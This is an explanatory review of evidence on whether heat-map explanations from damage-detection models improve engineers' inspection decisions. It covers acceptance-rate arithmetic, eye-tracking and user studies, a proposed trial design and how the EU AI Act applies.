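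Two rates are enough to measure reliance. Let *a_c* be the share of correct outputs that an engineer accepts, *a_w* the share of wrong outputs that the engineer accepts, and *q* the model's accuracy. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one, so the engineer's share of correct decisions is

$$D = q\,a_c + (1-q)(1-a_w)$$

In a hypothetical example, an engineer who sees only the model's answers accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. A convincing but uninformative map raises these rates to 95% and 55%, while an informative map changes them to 90% and 20%.

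| | No map | Convincing map | Informative map |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct outputs accepted | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40% | 55% | 20% |
| Correct decisions on 100 ordinary photographs (model right on 80) | 76 | 85 | 88 |
| Correct decisions on 100 photographs of hairline cracks (model right on 40) | 68 | 65 | 84 |

On ordinary photographs, the convincing map helps almost as much as the informative one because the engineer defers more often to a model that is usually right, even though the engineer is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. On the hairline cracks, where every wrong output is a missed crack, deferring more often does harm. The engineer misses 35 cracks with the convincing map, compared with 32 without a map and 16 with the informative one.

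A trial that used only ordinary photographs and reported only overall accuracy could therefore hardly show a difference between the two maps. To show one, it would need to include many cases where the model is wrong and report the two acceptance rates separately.

### Where inspectors look

Eye tracking can also help judge a heat map by showing whether it matches where inspectors look. In *Analysis of gaze patterns during facade inspection to understand inspector sense-making processes* (Saleem, Mayne and Napolitano, 2023), ten architectural-engineering students wore eye-tracking glasses while they inspected two campus buildings. Per unit of area, they spent almost three times as long looking at damage as at its surroundings. On the first building, cracks received the most attention, while the attention given to peeling paint did not differ significantly from that given to undamaged wall.

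Saleem and Napolitano (2024), in *Comparative analysis of saliency map algorithms in capturing visual priorities*, then compared what appear to be the same recordings with the output of three saliency models. One of their measures, normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), rescales a map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the *N* points where people looked:

$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

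Here *Pᵢ* is the map's value at point *i*, and *μ* and *σ* are the map's mean and standard deviation. A score of 0 is chance level. The table's other measure, AUC, shows how well the map separates the points people looked at from other points. Its chance level is 0.5.

| Model | NSS, building 1 | AUC, building 1 | NSS, building 2 | AUC, building 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EnDec | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
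| DeepGaze | −0.23 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| SALICON | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

Saleem and Napolitano conclude that SALICON performed slightly better than the other models and that such models are unsuitable for building inspection. The results for the first building support this, but on the second building, EnDec did clearly better than chance and much better than SALICON. The network they call DeepGaze comes from research on estimating which way a person's head is facing, so its poor result is unsurprising. Two facades are too few to rank the models.

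More importantly, these models predict where people will look in a picture. They do not explain a damage classifier, although researchers call both kinds of output "saliency maps". The mismatch with gaze is therefore not evidence against Grad-CAM or layer-wise relevance propagation.

Professional experience might make gaze a better standard. In *Evaluating Human Expert Knowledge in Damage Assessment Using Eye Tracking*, Saleem, Mayne and Napolitano (2024) asked 12 people, apparently four experts and eight novices, to find damage in photographs of Mayfield, Kentucky, after the tornadoes of December 2021. They had 20 seconds per photograph. The abstract reports significant differences between the groups, but none of the four main comparisons showed a significant difference (*p*-values from 0.31 to 0.97). Experts looked at structural elements more often (*p* = 0.037), though not for significantly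 longer (*p* = 0.13). After so many comparisons, one result at this level could easily be chance, and a study with four experts could easily miss a real difference.

The participants also looked at a passer-by, a poster and debris. When the researchers trained a network on everyone's gaze, its map of one test photograph was strongest near a fallen tree where there was a person, and weaker on the damaged facade. If a damage classifier's heat map showed the same pattern, an engineer would have good reason to worry about the classifier.

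Gaze is a poor standard for judging explanations, and an imperfect training target for XIDLE-Net, because it includes places that inspectors examine and then dismiss. In the facade study, Saleem and colleagues also note that a long look can mean either careful inspection or lapsed attention, and that their participants looked mostly at the lower part of the tall facades.

A fairer comparison would ask inspectors to mark, after each decision, which places supported it and which they had ruled out. Eye tracking is better suited to testing whether a heat map changes how inspectors search. For example, inspectors who see one crack highlighted might stop looking before they find a second.

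### Experiments on bridge and crack inspection

A limited literature search found no controlled study in which structural engineers or inspectors judged damage both with and without heat maps. This is consistent with *Shedding Light on Explainable AI* (2026), a review of 163 studies of explainable AI in transport infrastructure. Most of the reviewed studies that assessed the effect on decisions relied on experts' opinions of whether an explanation made engineering sense, and few measured errors or decision time. Love and colleagues also consider the evidence for explanations in construction generally weak, because it rests on expert beliefs and case-study demonstrations.

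The search may have missed a relevant study. One candidate is a thesis by Pathak (2024), *Evaluating Trust in AI-Assisted Bridge Inspection through VR*, which examined security, explainability and trust as people used AI tools in simulated bridge maintenance. Its stated aims concern how people interact with the tools and trust them, not how accurately people judge damage.

Several other experiments compared AI assistance with no assistance. In *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kim, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), six participants steered a robot around a small arena and counted cracks in printed pictures of concrete. Each had three minutes with a plain video feed and three minutes with a feed on which a detection model drew boxes around cracks. Average accuracy rose from 60% to 90%, and all six improved. Their ratings of mental demand fell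 from 7.8 to 3.2 out of 10.

This is a large improvement, but the study is a small pilot without statistical tests. The participants needed training to recognise cracks, so they were probably not inspectors. They reported only the total number of cracks, so a missed crack and a false alarm can cancel out.

*Immersive Bridge Inspection* (2025) reports even broader benefits from combining virtual reality with simulated AI prompts. Compared with manual inspection, detection took 51% less time and accuracy was 38% higher. Because the two aids were used together, these figures don't isolate the effect of the prompts. In *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, Dalilian and Nembhard (2024) used a more realistic assistant that was only 80% accurate. They found that vigilance and gaze patterns could influence performance both with and without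 the assistant.

None of these three comparisons isolates the effect of an explanation. To isolate it, a study would have to show every participant the model's answer and only some of them the heat map as well.

### What factories and hospitals add

*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) made this comparison. Workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 assessments of whether products had defects. Some workers saw only the AI's predictions, and others also saw heat maps. A second experiment tested radiologists. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

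The researchers concluded that heat maps improved performance. In a 2023 article for the World Economic Forum, they report that workers without heat maps were more than three times as likely to override a correct recommendation. This is much better evidence that heat maps are useful than an expert's opinion of a few overlays, because it comes from the decisions of people who do such work.

The threefold difference alone does not show that the workers relied on the model appropriately. In the invented example, the convincing map reduces wrongful overrides from 20% of correct outputs to 5%, a fourfold difference, but it also leads the engineer to accept more wrong outputs. Judging the workers' reliance also requires knowing how often they accepted wrong recommendations with and without the maps.

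How well the result applies to structures depends on the task. Electronic products of one type look nearly identical, so a worker knows what an intact one should look like and can quickly check the highlighted spot. Deciding whether a close-up of concrete shows a crack is fairly similar. Grading a building after an earthquake is a different kind of task, because every building is different, some damage may be hidden, and the grade depends on how the structure carries load. Radiology is probably closer to this kind of judgement, although radiologists often learn from later tests whether a diagnosis was right, while engineers who clear a building seldom get such a clear answer.

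Heat maps can also have drawbacks, especially if they highlight the wrong place. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld note that some studies found that people comply with false explanations. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* describes two experiments in a simulated chocolate factory that examined how the effect of highlights depends on the accuracy of both the AI's classification and the highlights. Participants always knew whether the AI had classified a mould of chocolate bars as faulty.

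The same distinction would be useful for cracks. If a model correctly labels a photograph "cracked" but its heat map highlights a nearby stain, an engineer could dismiss a real crack. If the map highlights only the smaller of two cracks, the engineer could record the wrong one. An average over all photographs would hide both problems.

Medicine has many more user studies than structural engineering, but they have not settled whether explanations help people decide. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, analysed 82 user studies and still write that the value of explainable AI needs to be proven in practice. They excluded 18 papers because the participants lacked relevant knowledge and 19 because people had simulated the AI. The pilot with the robot and the experiment with simulated prompts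 would probably fail these criteria too.

### A trial for structural damage

An experiment with engineers should include a third group, who see the model's answer with a map from a simple edge detector as a placebo. If the edge map improves decisions as much as Grad-CAM does, the benefit comes from drawing attention to dark lines, not from information about the model.

The number of wrong outputs largely determines how big the trial has to be. Suppose a map reduces the acceptance of wrong outputs from 40% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

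$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4\times0.6+0.2\times0.8)}{(0.4-0.2)^2} \approx 78$$

judgements of wrong outputs. If the model is wrong on a fifth of the photographs, that means about 390 judgements per group. The real number would be higher, because several judgements by one engineer are not independent. Researchers could include more errors to save time, but engineers would then probably notice that the model was poor and trust it less than they would in practice.

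Trials would also need a reliable record of the structure's true condition. In *Reduction of variability in visual inspection results*, five inspectors rated the same bridge in Ecuador from drone images, on a scale from 1 (satisfactory) to 6 (unacceptable risk or imminent failure). Their ratings ranged from 4 to 6. If a trial treated one inspector's opinion as the correct answer, it could count a sensible disagreement with the model as a mistake. Measured crack widths or load tests in a laboratory would be a better reference.

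### What a heat map leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful heat map provides only part of the information an engineer needs to make a decision. In the German procedure that *dacl10k* describes, the final inspection report grades the defects and recommends repairs, load limits for traffic or a new structure. A heat map helps locate the defect but contributes little else to that report.

Crack width is the simplest omission, as the large errors on the masonry walls showed, so an engineer still has to measure it separately.

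The cause matters just as much, because it determines the repair. Shrinking concrete, corroding reinforcement and shifting foundations can all crack a wall. An engineer tells these causes apart by the crack's direction and position, rust stains, and whether the crack is still growing. A heat map that highlights the crack would look much the same in all three cases.

How dangerous damage is depends on the load path, the route by which a structure carries its weight and other loads to the ground. A wide crack in a partition wall may be harmless, while a narrower one in a column that supports several floors may require evacuation. Information about the load path can help people find the important damage. In *Mining Observation and Cognitive Behavior Process Patterns of Bridge Inspector* (2022), engineers worked with reports and three-dimensional models of a bridge. Inexperienced engineers could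 find the critical defects when they also had a baseline showing the bridge's stresses and deformation without defects.

In *Characterizing Human Explanation Strategies to Inform the Design of Explainable AI*, Shin, Holstein and colleagues (2021) asked 60 crowdworkers to explain how they had judged building damage in satellite images, and identified six main strategies. Crowdworkers are not engineers, but a heat map, which only colours regions, is unlikely to support all six strategies.

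A heat map also doesn't show how uncertain the model is. After the usual rescaling, a photograph with a probability of 0.55 for "cracked" can have the same map as one with 0.99. Printing the probability next to the map would help, but perhaps not enough. In the robot experiment, the display included a confidence score for each box, yet Kim and colleagues report that participants were irritated by, among other things, a lack of transparent confidence cues. Frustration fell only from 5.0 to 4.8 out of 10. It would be more useful to tell engineers how often outputs with a similar score have been wrong on similar structures.

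### Maps as a guide to where to look

The best case for heat maps is a modest one, that they show engineers where to look first. An engineer with thousands of photographs can't study every part of each one. The map doesn't need to show the width or cause of damage, because the engineer will examine the place anyway. It also doesn't need to be very faithful to the model, as long as it highlights damage often enough to save time.

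*Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* proposes a similar division of labour for bridge decks in Japan, where inspectors examine road bridges closely every five years and experienced inspectors are becoming scarcer. The AI only displays possible cracks, and inspectors remain responsible for the close visual inspection. This rule is important because inspectors who looked only at the coloured regions would miss every crack that the model had missed.

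Boxes and segmentation outlines can also show where a crack is, so agencies should compare heat maps with both, and with no guidance.

### What inspection rules and the EU AI Act ask for

Inspection procedures mostly set requirements for people and records. The German procedure requires a trained engineer and a graded list of defects. According to Saleem and colleagues' tornado study, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's guide to preliminary damage assessment stresses the assessors' experience and training. An agency that follows such rules needs an explanation that it can file with the inspection record and reproduce later. *Shedding Light on Explainable AI* likewise says that explanations used in audits should be traceable and reproducible. For a heat map, that means storing the model version, the explanation method and its settings along with the image.

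Professional interest in explanations is growing. However, *AI-Based approaches for post-earthquake damage assessment* (Namba, 2026), a review in a journal of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, lists limited interpretability and insufficient integration with decision-making among the obstacles to practical use.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets legal duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses does not name the inspection of bridges or buildings. It does include safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, and systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency services. Whether damage assessment counts therefore depends on what the system does:

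| Use | Probable status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Closing a traffic lane automatically when a bridge camera detects severe damage | Plausibly high-risk, as a safety component of road traffic |
| Ranking collapsed buildings to decide where rescue teams go first | Plausibly high-risk, as a system for dispatching emergency services |
| Sorting photographs before an engineer inspects the bridge | Probably not high-risk, especially if the engineer examines everything anyway |

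These are interpretations of the Act's text, and regulators or courts could disagree. The Act also exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, provided they pose no significant risk of harm.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but it does not require heat maps. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it when necessary. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but this right does not cover systems in the critical-infrastructure category, which includes road traffic.

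Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery and lifts. Developers of damage-assessment systems therefore have time to test how their explanations affect engineers' decisions. Even a clear heat map would work against the Act's requirement for human oversight if it made engineers accept more wrong outputs.
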